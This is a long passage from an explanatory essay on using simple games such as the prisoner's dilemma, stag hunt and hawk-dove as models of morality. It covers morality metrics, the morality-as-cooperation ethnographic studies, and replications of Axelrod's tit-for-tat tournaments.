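# Simple games as models of morality, and how moral scores defined on them could be tested against human judgement

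## The games and the two uses made of them in ethics

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. Philosophers, economists and biologists have used very small games as toy models of morality, which deliberately leave out most features of the situations they represent. For example, two neighbours who could help each other become two players with two moves each. Some of these researchers want to know why people act morally when selfishness seems to benefit them more. Others look to the games for moral advice, and a few have tried to write a formula that scores how morally a player behaves. Much of this work uses one game, the prisoner's dilemma.

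### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, not the police) and confession "defecting".

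In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) replaced prison terms with points, and much of the later literature has kept his numbers. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing their own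 move alone.

Other numbers would do as well if they kept the same order, with the temptation to defect (5) highest, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0). Most authors also require the reward to exceed the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) describes another common version, the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Mutual cooperation then yields *b* − *c* each, mutual defection yields nothing, and a lone cooperator loses *c* while the other gains *b*.

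The donation game makes it easier to see why moral philosophers took an interest. Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two readings. The more common one is that the game shows a conflict between what is rational for an individual and what is good for a group. The other is that it shows a choice between a selfish act and an altruistic one, because cooperating always helps the other player and lowers the cooperator's own score. With Axelrod's numbers, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's score by 2 points and raises the other's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the other's by 4. David Gauthier, who built a moral theory on game theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), thought this structure revealed something important about morality.

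Neither reading requires players who care only about themselves. A sister's payoffs can include her concern for her brother, as Axelrod points out, and the two may still disagree about what to do. The model assumes only that concern for others does not settle every question of when to cooperate.

### Repeated play and the chance of another round

In a single round, neither player can respond to what the other did. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, so each can reward or punish the other's past moves.

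Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both have reason to defect in it. Since both expect defection in round 100 whatever happens, cooperating in round 99 brings no later benefit, and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. It fails only when the players do not know which round is the last. Modellers therefore usually assume a constant probability δ that another round follows each round. The expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average.

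Whether cooperation earns more than defection depends on δ. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you get 3 points a round and can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total. If you always defect, you get 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, so you can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore earns more when δ is above 1/2. With δ = 0.9, cooperation earns an expected 30 points and defection 14. With δ = 0.2, the game will probably end after the first round, and cooperation earns an expected 3.75 points and defection 5.25. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, gave the general condition, which is that cooperation through reciprocity can last if "the shadow of the future is long enough".

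A long future makes reciprocity worthwhile only with a partner who reciprocates. A player whose partner defects in every round can do no better than to do the same, however large δ is.

### Five strategies

A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's move, or the probability of each move, after every possible history. An IPD allows an enormous number of strategies, but researchers mostly use a handful.

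| Strategy | First move | If the other just cooperated | If the other just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Usually defect, sometimes cooperate |
| Grudger | Cooperate | Cooperate, unless the other has ever defected | Defect for ever |

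The first four are reactive strategies, meaning that after the opening move, the chance of cooperating depends only on the other player's last move. Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write such a strategy as the probabilities of cooperating on the first move, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat replaces the final 0 with a small number, written ε in the game theory text *Direct reciprocity*. At ε = 0.1, the player lets one defection in ten go unpunished.

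Grudger, which many game theorists call Grim, is the unforgiving partner in the calculation above. It needs a longer memory than tit-for-tat. If the other player defects in round 2 and cooperates in round 3, tit-for-tat cooperates again in round 4 and Grudger does not. Because tit-for-tat resumes cooperation, it is slightly easier to exploit. A player can defect against it once for 5 points, take 0 in the next round while it retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This is unprofitable if δ is at least 2/3, whereas the threshold for Grudger is only 1/2.

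The differences matter most when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If both players are Grudgers, one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Two generous tit-for-tat players return to cooperating as soon as one of them happens to forgive.

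Here are five rounds of tit-for-tat against always defect.

| Round | Tit-for-tat plays | Always defect plays | Points to tit-for-tat | Points to always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

Always defect finishes 5 points ahead, all of them from the first round. But over the same five rounds, two tit-for-tat players would have earned 15 points each, and two players who always defect would have earned 5 each. How well a strategy does depends on the strategy it plays against.

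The table is also a rough moral record, but it is hard to judge the players by it. Tit-for-tat cooperated in one round out of five and always defect in none, so their scores are close on a simple count of good deeds. Most readers will probably feel that this count misses something, since tit-for-tat defected only against a player who had defected first. We also cannot tell from the moves which strategy produced them, because Grudger would have played the same five. Rossetti and Hilbe note a similar problem when two players cooperate in every round, since an observer cannot tell whether they would cooperate with anyone or would stop at the first defection.

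### Explaining morality and measuring it

Theorists who use such games to explain morality ask why moral behaviour, or a moral norm, exists. Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a well-known example in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), which Keith Hankins and Peter Vanderschraaf retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). Two soldiers man mortars in a mountain pass. If both stay, they stop the enemy but will almost surely be injured. If both run, the enemy overtakes and captures them. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies. Whatever the other does, each soldier does better by running. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the soldiers need something to keep them both at their posts. Ullmann-Margalit argued that moral norms serve this purpose, because people who feel committed to keeping their promises, and who punish those who break them, can reach outcomes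 that calculating individuals would miss.

Axelrod asked the related question of when cooperation could arise among egoists with no authority over them. Explanations of this kind attribute the appearance or survival of a behaviour to its payoffs and leave out people's motives. Rossetti and Hilbe say that evolutionary models show in which environments cooperation would be adaptive, but leave aside the emotions and values that lead a person to cooperate.

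Explaining a norm does not establish that anyone ought to follow it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* raises this objection and gives a good test case. A contract in which a debtor sells himself into slavery might benefit both him and the master, yet most people think it wrong. If so, an arrangement can benefit both parties and still be immoral. Some philosophers, including Gauthier, have tried to connect mutual advantage to morality by arguing that rational people would agree to certain principles and that this agreement justifies them, but that further claim needs its own defence.

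The games are also used to measure morality. A morality metric is a formula that assigns a player or strategy a number meant to measure how morally it behaves. Aaronson, in *Eigenmorality* (2014), describes a project by his student Tyler Singer-Clark, who ran an IPD tournament between computer programs and then asked which of them had acted morally, using only their sequences of moves. A morality metric need not involve the payoffs. Always defect beat tit-for-tat by 9 points to 4 in the table above, but that is not evidence that it behaved morally.

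Aaronson argues that the programs only ran their code, and that "utility" is as much an observer's interpretation of their moves as "morality" is. He is replying to the objection that they were trying only to win points, not to behave morally. His argument seems right, and it permits anyone to compute a moral score, but it gives no reason to trust a particular one. That requires some standard outside the formula, such as the verdicts of people who look at the same moves. Measuring morality has also had much less attention than explaining it. As late as 2023, Molnar and colleagues wrote that work on measuring the morality of IPD strategies was largely lacking.

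Another, independent distinction is between models of moral conduct, which represent what people do, and models of moral judgement, which represent how someone evaluates what they do. Axelrod's IPD is a model of conduct only. It has two players and no audience, and he deliberately left out reputations. Anyone who scores the players adds an observer from outside the game. Of two observers watching the same game, one might excuse all four of tit-for-tat's defections as retaliation, while the other might think it should have tried a friendly move by round 3.

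Explanations usually concern conduct and metrics usually concern judgement, but not always. A theorist can also try to explain why people judge as they do, and can build a game in which players earn good or bad reputations. A metric can be offered either as a description of how people judge or as a claim about what is moral. If a survey finds that most people disagree with a metric's ranking, the metric has failed as a description of their judgements. Someone who offered it as a moral claim could answer that most people are mistaken, but would have to argue for that on other grounds.

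### How the games came into ethics

The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. On 2 December 1954 Richard Braithwaite gave an inaugural lecture at Cambridge about two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other's playing. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, worked out geometrically how an arbitrator could divide the playing time fairly. His musicians could make binding agreements, so they faced a bargaining problem and not a prisoner's dilemma. He meant to give advice, not to explain morality or score anyone. Suppes (1958), in his review of the book, reported the standard complaint that no actual moral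 dilemma comes with such precise numbers, and answered that textbook examples in mechanics are just as artificial. His reply answers the charge that the example is silly, but it leaves open whether real dilemmas have such numbers at all. Braithwaite also predicted that game theory would transform moral philosophy. Hankins and Vanderschraaf judge that it has made significant inroads but has not changed philosophy as it changed some of the social sciences.

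Axelrod became interested in the subject through international politics and a worry about nuclear war. He invited experts to submit programs for an IPD tournament, received fourteen, and then held a second tournament with sixty-two entries. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common in a population, to explain parts of the social contract. Aaronson's 2014 essay was about measurement rather than explanation. He had the idea around 1997, as a sixteen-year-old student who admired how search engines rank web pages, and Singer-Clark eventually implemented it in a thesis project.

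This history leaves several questions open. What does a table of payoffs leave out of a moral situation? Do tournaments and evolutionary models explain why people behave morally, or only why they cooperate? How do the proposed metrics calculate their scores, and where do those scores go wrong? Only experiments can show how people judge players whose moves they can see, whether what people do and say in a laboratory game carries over to life outside it, and how a researcher could test whether a metric agrees with human judgement.

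## How a moral situation is turned into a game, and what is lost

Someone has to write a payoff table before an everyday moral problem can be analysed as a game. Suppose two flatmates, Ruth and Dan, both like a clean flat and dislike cleaning. Dan has not cleaned for a month, and last week Ruth stopped cleaning too. Their friends disagree about who is in the wrong. To turn the quarrel into a prisoner's dilemma, a modeller has to choose the players, their options, their payoffs, what they know and whether they play again. Each choice leaves out something the friends would want to know.

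### From a dirty kitchen to a payoff table

In game theory a player is someone who makes a choice in the game, so Ruth and Dan are players. Their neighbour can smell the bins, but she is not a player, because nothing she does affects the outcome. Ruth's baby, who crawls on the kitchen floor, is not a player either. The modeller can include the baby's health in Ruth's payoffs, but then it counts only as far as Ruth cares about it. Leaving the baby out is a serious omission in a model of morality, since many people think we have strong duties to infants, animals and others who cannot return a favour. Aaronson raises a similar difficulty when he asks whether someone who gives no money to starving children has refused to cooperate with them, which in a game depends on whether the modeller made the children players.

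The modeller then cuts each player's options down to two, cleaning and not cleaning. Ruth could also clean badly, draw up a rota, pay a cleaner, shout at Dan or move out. Suppose she could move into her sister's spare room, and living there would be worth 2 points a week to Ruth. On Axelrod's numbers she gets 1 point a week when neither she nor Dan cleans, so she would rather move out than live like that. If Dan cannot afford the rent alone, she can make him do more than his share by threatening to leave. A model with only two moves leaves out this threat and the power it gives her over him.

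The moves also need names, and "cooperate" and "defect" are loaded words that may sway anyone who later judges the players. These names also leave out intentions. Dan's month of idleness counts as four weekly defections whether he was lazy, had glandular fever or wanted to make a point about Ruth's own habits. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) gives the harsher example of citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours and who feel immense guilt about it. They would look no better than willing informers if only their moves were recorded.

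The next step is to assign payoffs. With Axelrod's numbers, a clean flat without any effort is worth 5 to each flatmate, sharing the work is worth 3, living in dirt 1 and doing all the work 0. Using the same numbers for both assumes that they are in the same position, which flatmates seldom are. Suppose Ruth has asthma, so a dirty flat is worth −2 to her instead of 1. If Dan doesn't clean, she now does better by cleaning alone, which gives her 0. Dan still does better by not cleaning, whether or not she cleans. So Ruth cleans, Dan doesn't, and he gets 5 points to her 0. The new payoffs represent how her illness weakens her position, but not any claim she may have on his help.

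A game can also lose information about need, because game theorists usually give each player's payoffs a separate scale and do not assume that a point means the same to Ruth as to Dan. If we add 10 to each of Dan's payoffs, he gets 15, 13, 11 or 10. Neither player has any new reason to clean or not to clean, so every prediction stays the same. But if the points are comparable, Dan is now far better off than Ruth in every outcome, and many people would think this relevant to what he owes her.

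The modeller must also decide what the players know. In the standard game, both know the whole table and neither sees the other's current move before choosing. Real flatmates can be mistaken. Ruth may have thought it was Dan's turn, and we usually excuse honest mistakes like that. Aaronson thinks we should not hold someone accountable for sheltering a burglar if they did not know about the burglary.

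The game also leaves out promises. Suppose Ruth and Dan agreed on a rota on Sunday. If nobody enforces it, and breaking one's word does not in itself lower one's payoff, the payoffs are the same as before the agreement and defection still dominates. Most people would think worse of Dan for skipping his turn if he had promised to take it, but in the game his move is the same defection whether or not he promised.

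Last, the modeller decides whether play repeats. The kitchen will get dirty again, so an iterated game fits better than a single round. But the iterated game leaves out anything that happened before its first round. If Dan paid Ruth's rent last winter when she lost her job, that might explain why he expects her to do the cleaning now, but it isn't part of the game. The game also usually assumes a constant chance of another round, which neither player controls, although real people often decide how long a relationship lasts.

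Modellers can put many of these things back by adding a third flatmate, a move for leaving, unequal payoffs or private knowledge of an illness. Each addition makes the game harder to solve and brings in numbers that someone has to estimate. How much an omission matters depends on the purpose of the model. A modeller can probably ignore Dan's glandular fever when explaining why cleaning rotas collapse in shared flats, but a morality metric is meant to judge which flatmate behaved worse, and that judgement has to take his illness into account.

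### What the payoffs measure

So far the numbers have stood for comfort and effort. They could instead stand for everything Ruth and Dan care about, including fairness, each other's happiness and a clear conscience. Writers on the prisoner's dilemma do not always say which they mean, although the difference matters a good deal.

If the payoffs are material, they leave out moral motives, and the proof that defection dominates applies only to people who care about nothing but material results. If the payoffs include everything Ruth cares about, the proof applies to her as she is, but we can no longer assume that she faces a prisoner's dilemma. The usual story avoids this problem by stipulating what the prisoners care about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, both care much more about their own freedom than about each other's welfare, but we cannot stipulate this about flatmates.

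For example, suppose each flatmate feels guilty about leaving the work to someone who is doing their share, and let *g* be the number of points this guilt subtracts from their payoff. Neither feels guilty if neither cleans. The first number in each cell is Ruth's payoff.

| | Dan cleans | Dan does not clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth cleans** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *g* |
| **Ruth does not clean** | 5 − *g*, 0 | 1, 1 |

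If Dan cleans, Ruth gets 3 by cleaning and 5 − *g* by not cleaning. When *g* is 1, she gets 4 by not cleaning, so mild guilt does not change her choice. Once *g* exceeds 2, she does better by cleaning. The same goes for Dan, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. But if Dan does not clean, Ruth still gets 0 by cleaning and 1 by not cleaning, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

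Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. (In the textbook version, hunting hare while the other waits for the stag is at least as good as both hunting hare, which here requires *g* to be no more than 4. Above 4 the two equilibria remain.)

Ruth's best choice now depends on what she expects Dan to do. If she thinks he will clean with probability *p*, cleaning brings her 3*p* on average and not cleaning brings (5 − *g*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Cleaning is better when *p* is above 1/(*g* − 1), which is 1/2 at *g* = 3 and 2/3 at *g* = 2.5. A conscientious person may therefore refuse to cooperate simply because she does not trust the other player.

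Now suppose that only Ruth has a conscience. Whatever she does, Dan does better by not cleaning. If she knows this, she does not clean either. A visitor sees two people living in a filthy flat and cannot tell from their moves that one of them would gladly have shared the work. Ruth's guilt would benefit her only if she lived with someone similar and they could recognise this in each other. The online notebook *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* (2001) reports a related argument by the economist Robert Frank, that sentiments such as loyalty and honesty make some profitable joint undertakings possible. It adds that they do so only if people cannot easily override or fake them.

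Other feelings produce other games. Suppose Ruth feels no guilt but gives each of Dan's points some fraction of the weight she gives her own. If Dan cleans, she joins him when the fraction is above 2/3, because cleaning loses her 2 points and gains him 3. If Dan does not clean, she cleans when the fraction is above 1/4, because she loses 1 point and he gains 4. So if she cares half as much about Dan as about herself, she cleans only when he does not, which is an odd way for a fairly kind person to behave.

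Volkov adds anger to the game. In his version the four payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an angry player sometimes punishes a defector, who loses 2 points in the simulations. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 4 points without punishment and 2 with it, while cooperating always brings 3, so cooperating is better on average if punishment is more likely than not. Anger changes the other player's payoffs, whereas guilt changes only the payoffs of the person who feels it. Volkov admits that this is a very poor model of anger, and means it only to show that a modeller can include such motives. Some critics deny that modellers can do this, and say that games can capture only behaviour that looks moral.

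Many economists instead treat payoffs as only a summary of choices. On this view, saying that Dan's payoff from defecting is higher means only that he would defect. If Ruth cooperates in what we took to be a prisoner's dilemma, we wrote down the wrong table. Players in a real prisoner's dilemma then defect by definition, so their payoffs cannot explain why they defect.

Material payoffs seem better for judging players. If Ruth's payoffs already include her conscience, then by that measure she gives up nothing when she cleans for Dan's sake. With material payoffs, we can at least see that she helped Dan and left herself worse off, though we would still have to find out why.

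### Other games for other moral problems

The prisoner's dilemma represents the temptation to exploit others or the fear of being exploited by them. Many moral problems are not like this. In a stag hunt, neither player wants to exploit a cooperator, but they lack confidence in each other. Volkov reports that the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander used the stag hunt to study trust. A promise may be more useful in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects the other to keep it has good reason to keep it too.

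Hawk-dove is a game about restraint. Suppose Ruth and Dan both want the one good armchair, which is worth 4 points. A "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" won't fight. If both are hawks, each wins half the time and the loser suffers 10 points of damage, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the chair and gets 4 points, while the dove gets 0. Two doves share it and get 2 each. The best reply to a hawk is to give way, and the best reply to a dove is to fight, so when neither randomises, the stable outcomes have one hawk and one dove. Two flatmates who each cared half as much about the other as about themselves would face the same pattern over the cleaning, since each would want to do the opposite of the other. A rule that whoever sat down first keeps the chair would prevent the fights, but it would be fair only if both had a reasonable chance of getting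 there first.

Questions of fairness arise more directly in divide-the-cake. In Volkov's version, two people each demand 3, 5 or 7 slices of a ten-slice cake. They get what they demanded if the demands add up to ten or less, and otherwise nothing. If one demands 7, the other does best by demanding 3, and if one demands 5, the other does best by demanding 5. So there are three equilibria in pure moves: 5 and 5, 7 and 3, and 3 and 7. Most people in Western societies would call the equal split fair, but the standard analysis doesn't favour it over the other two.

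Braithwaite's two musicians also have to divide something, their playing time, but here one has more power than the other. Volkov gives this version of their problem, with Matthew's payoff first.

| | Luke plays | Luke does not play |
|---|---|---|
| **Matthew plays** | 0, 1 | 4, 3 |
| **Matthew does not play** | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |

Each likes best to play alone, and next best to listen while the other plays. But when both play, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 1. Suppose they will both play if they cannot agree. John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, where each person's gain is measured from what he would get without an agreement. If Luke always plays alone, each gains 3, and the product is 9. If Matthew always plays alone, he gains 4 and Luke gains 2, and the product is 8. Any mixture of the two gives a product below 9, so under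 Nash's proposal Matthew should give up playing altogether.

This is only because the noise of both playing hurts him more, so he has more to fear if the talks fail. Many people would think this a poor reason to silence him. A modeller can therefore include unequal power in a game and still get an answer that people find unjust.

### Morality as a set of solutions to cooperation problems

If different games fit different moral problems, a list of games might cover much of morality. This is the idea behind morality-as-cooperation, the theory that makes the best case for using games in ethics. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. It takes seven such problems from game theory and evolutionary biology, matches each to a moral value, and predicts that people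 everywhere will regard the corresponding behaviour as good. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to only one of the seven, social exchange, where the solution is reciprocity.

They tested the prediction on ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living with a community. The ethnographies covered 60 societies, sampled to represent all regions of the world, with at least 1,200 pages on each. The team extracted 3,460 paragraphs from an archive of these texts, taking those that indexers had filed under ethics or norms and those found by a further search. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs they had picked out as relevant. The three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

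The coders ended with 962 observations, of which 961 were favourable. The table gives the favourable ones.

| Problem | Moral value | Favourable paragraphs | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Family values | 214 | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Group loyalty | 127 | 44 |
| Social exchange | Reciprocity | 151 | 43 |
| Contests: showing strength | Bravery | 101 | 32 |
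| Contests: giving way | Respect for superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 17 | 9 |
| Recognising prior possession | Property rights | 218 | 54 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the same people approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues found no significant difference between regions in how often the values appeared.

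The finding may still be true, but 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coding rules made a favourable count easy to get. Coders were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The codebook defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so approval of raids on outsiders would not have counted against the theory. The archive search also used headings such as "Mutual Aid", which would tend to turn up passages about helpful behaviour.

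The coders also disagreed quite often at first. Their agreement was 0.58 overall and only 0.14 for fairness (dividing disputed resources), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The third coder had counted sharing in general, while Curry and colleagues wanted only cases where sharing settled or prevented a conflict. They reply that coders disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, but never about whether it was favourable or unfavourable. That is a fair defence of the main result but not of the separate figures, and the figure for fairness rests on 17 paragraphs from nine societies. Curry and colleagues think that gaps in the ethnographies explain many of the missing values, since they found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43).

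In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later analysed the archive with a program that counted how often words for each value and its opposite appeared. They wrote the initial word lists, added related words from a lexical database, and removed false matches by hand. This method let them add 196 societies to the original 60. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in all regions, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. They also report that the program's results matched the earlier hand coding well enough to validate the method.

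The larger sample helps with the worry that the first 60 societies were unusual. It helps less with the worry about coding, because a word count can show that an ethnographer wrote about debts or theft but not what the community thought of them. The study is also not very independent of the first, since one of its authors devised the theory and the texts came from the same archive.

Critics have also objected to the theory's scope. In comments published with the study by Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that one would have to show not only that people moralise cooperation but also that they moralise nothing else. He thinks they plainly moralise other things. People everywhere care how others treat the dead, and their outrage at a man caught having sex with a pig has little to do with how well he cooperates. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral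 Reasoning and Judgment* similarly objects that the theory neglects disgust.

Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules prevent cooperation. Many people oppose the sale of kidneys even when buyer and seller would both gain, because they regard the human body as sacred. The philosopher David Wong mentions ideals of a worthwhile life, such as the Confucian appreciation of graceful ritual, which people value partly for its beauty.

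Curry and colleagues answer that much of sexual morality may concern cooperation about sex, so that infidelity is a breach of contract and attracting someone else's partner is a kind of theft. They suggest that Hindus may refuse to kill cows because they see them as family. They also say that a cooperative act will count as bad only when it conflicts with some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. They present these suggestions as hypotheses for later tests, and some are plausible. But if every awkward case is explained as another kind of cooperation, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. The evidence supports the claim that people in very many societies approve of these seven kinds of behaviour, but it does not show that morality consists of them.

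Even if only the narrower claim by Curry and colleagues is right, an IPD player's record of cooperation and defection with a stranger bears on just one moral value out of seven, reciprocity. But their codebook lists both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise as examples of reciprocity. In an earlier dataset they cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. So the study doesn't show whether tit-for-tat, which always retaliates, is more or less moral than generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes doesn't.

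### Can something so simple explain anything?

The economist Robert Sugden defended simple models in *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his examples was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter sit on a checkerboard and each moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up sharply divided even when every counter would stay put in a mixed neighbourhood. Sugden thought that Schelling had built an imaginary city that could have been real, rather than taking a real city and stripping away the details. On this view, we can reason from the imaginary city to actual ones much as we reason from cities we know to one we have not visited. How far we should trust the inference depends on how credible the imaginary world is, which Sugden compared with the credibility of a realistic novel.

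On this view, we should ask whether two people could live as Ruth and Dan do in the game, and whether real flatmates resemble them in the ways that matter. The game's omissions are not an objection in themselves. This is a reasonable account of why such games can be instructive, but its weakness is that different games can easily be credible for the same flat. Both flatmates may be tempted to shirk, or each may be happy to do a fair share but doubt that the other will. We would need evidence about actual people to know which case we are dealing with.

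Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, argue that such evidence has rarely supported the game. They count almost 16,000 articles about the prisoner's dilemma since 1960, yet conclude that it has largely failed to explain anything of interest to social scientists or biologists. Their main case is Axelrod's celebrated account of the First World War. On parts of the Western Front, enemy units that faced each other for long periods avoided shooting to kill, and Axelrod explained their restraint as reciprocity in an IPD. Northcott and Alexandrova examine this account in detail, judge its success greatly overstated, and think the same is probably true of other applications.

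A soldier who would feel guilty about killing a man who was sparing him might prefer mutual restraint to a free shot. If both sides felt this way, they were in a stag hunt rather than a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a truce could last without any threat of retaliation. We would expect a long truce in either game, so we cannot tell from the truce alone which one the soldiers were playing.

The players' behaviour near the end might show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A soldier who knows that his unit will leave tomorrow has no later retaliation to fear. In a prisoner's dilemma he would do better to shoot, but in a stag hunt he would still hold his fire as long as he expected the other side to do the same. The same test would work on Ruth and Dan in the last week of their lease, provided they have stopped quarrelling by then and have been sharing the cleaning. If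 their own payoffs match Axelrod's, neither will clean that week. If each would feel guilty enough about leaving the work to the other, and trusts the other to feel the same, they may well both clean.

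## What tournaments and evolutionary models can show about morality

Suppose Ruth and Dan's quarrel is an iterated prisoner's dilemma, with no guilt to turn it into a stag hunt. Each then needs a strategy. Axelrod ran his tournaments to find a good one, and many readers also took the result as moral advice. Other theorists have used similar games to explain where moral rules come from, by modelling populations of players who copy successful strategies.

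### Axelrod's two tournaments

In the first tournament, each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose its moves at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defected would get 200. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 points per match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

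The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that did not defect first. The eighth averaged 472 points a match, and the ninth, which was not nice, averaged only 401. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the other player has. It won the tournament because both it and its opponents scored well in most of its matches.

Axelrod sent an analysis of these results to the entrants in the second tournament, so they knew which program they had to beat. He also no longer told entrants how long a match would last, so that nobody could plan to defect in the final round. There were 62 entries, plus the random program, and tit-for-tat won again.

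Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A nice player avoids starting quarrels in which both sides lose points. Retaliation gives the other player less reason to keep trying to exploit it, and forgiveness lets the two return to cooperation afterwards. Clarity helps because an opponent who understands what tit-for-tat is doing can work out that cooperating will earn more points.

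William Press, a physicist and computer scientist, recalls in the review Inference (2021) that tit-for-tat seemed to embody the Golden Rule, and that its generous version seemed to embody the advice to turn the other cheek. The comparison with the Golden Rule is loose, because that rule tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us, whereas a tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move.

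### The entrants and the scoring

A strategy's score depends on its opponents, so the lessons might hold only for the programs that people happened to send in. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The code that ran the tournament is lost, but the programs survive, and the team got them working on modern computers and replayed the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod might have announced another winner with different luck. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can escape cycles of retaliation, and it checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent looks random or hostile.

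Knight and colleagues then tested whether tit-for-tat would still have won if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They added every combination of one to four strategies from a library of 209 later ones, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy and at least 60% of those with two, three or four. So, given the original entrants, its victory was not just luck.

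But those entrants were unusually cooperative. On average they cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many had been written with tit-for-tat's earlier success in mind. When Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament, later strategies took the first 15 places and Borufsen's program, in sixteenth, did best of the originals. The leaders cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker players. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious, meaning they should not try to outscore their opponent. The advice to be nice still fits these results when there are no mistakes, but so does the advice "Be a little envious" and "It is acceptable to be clever".

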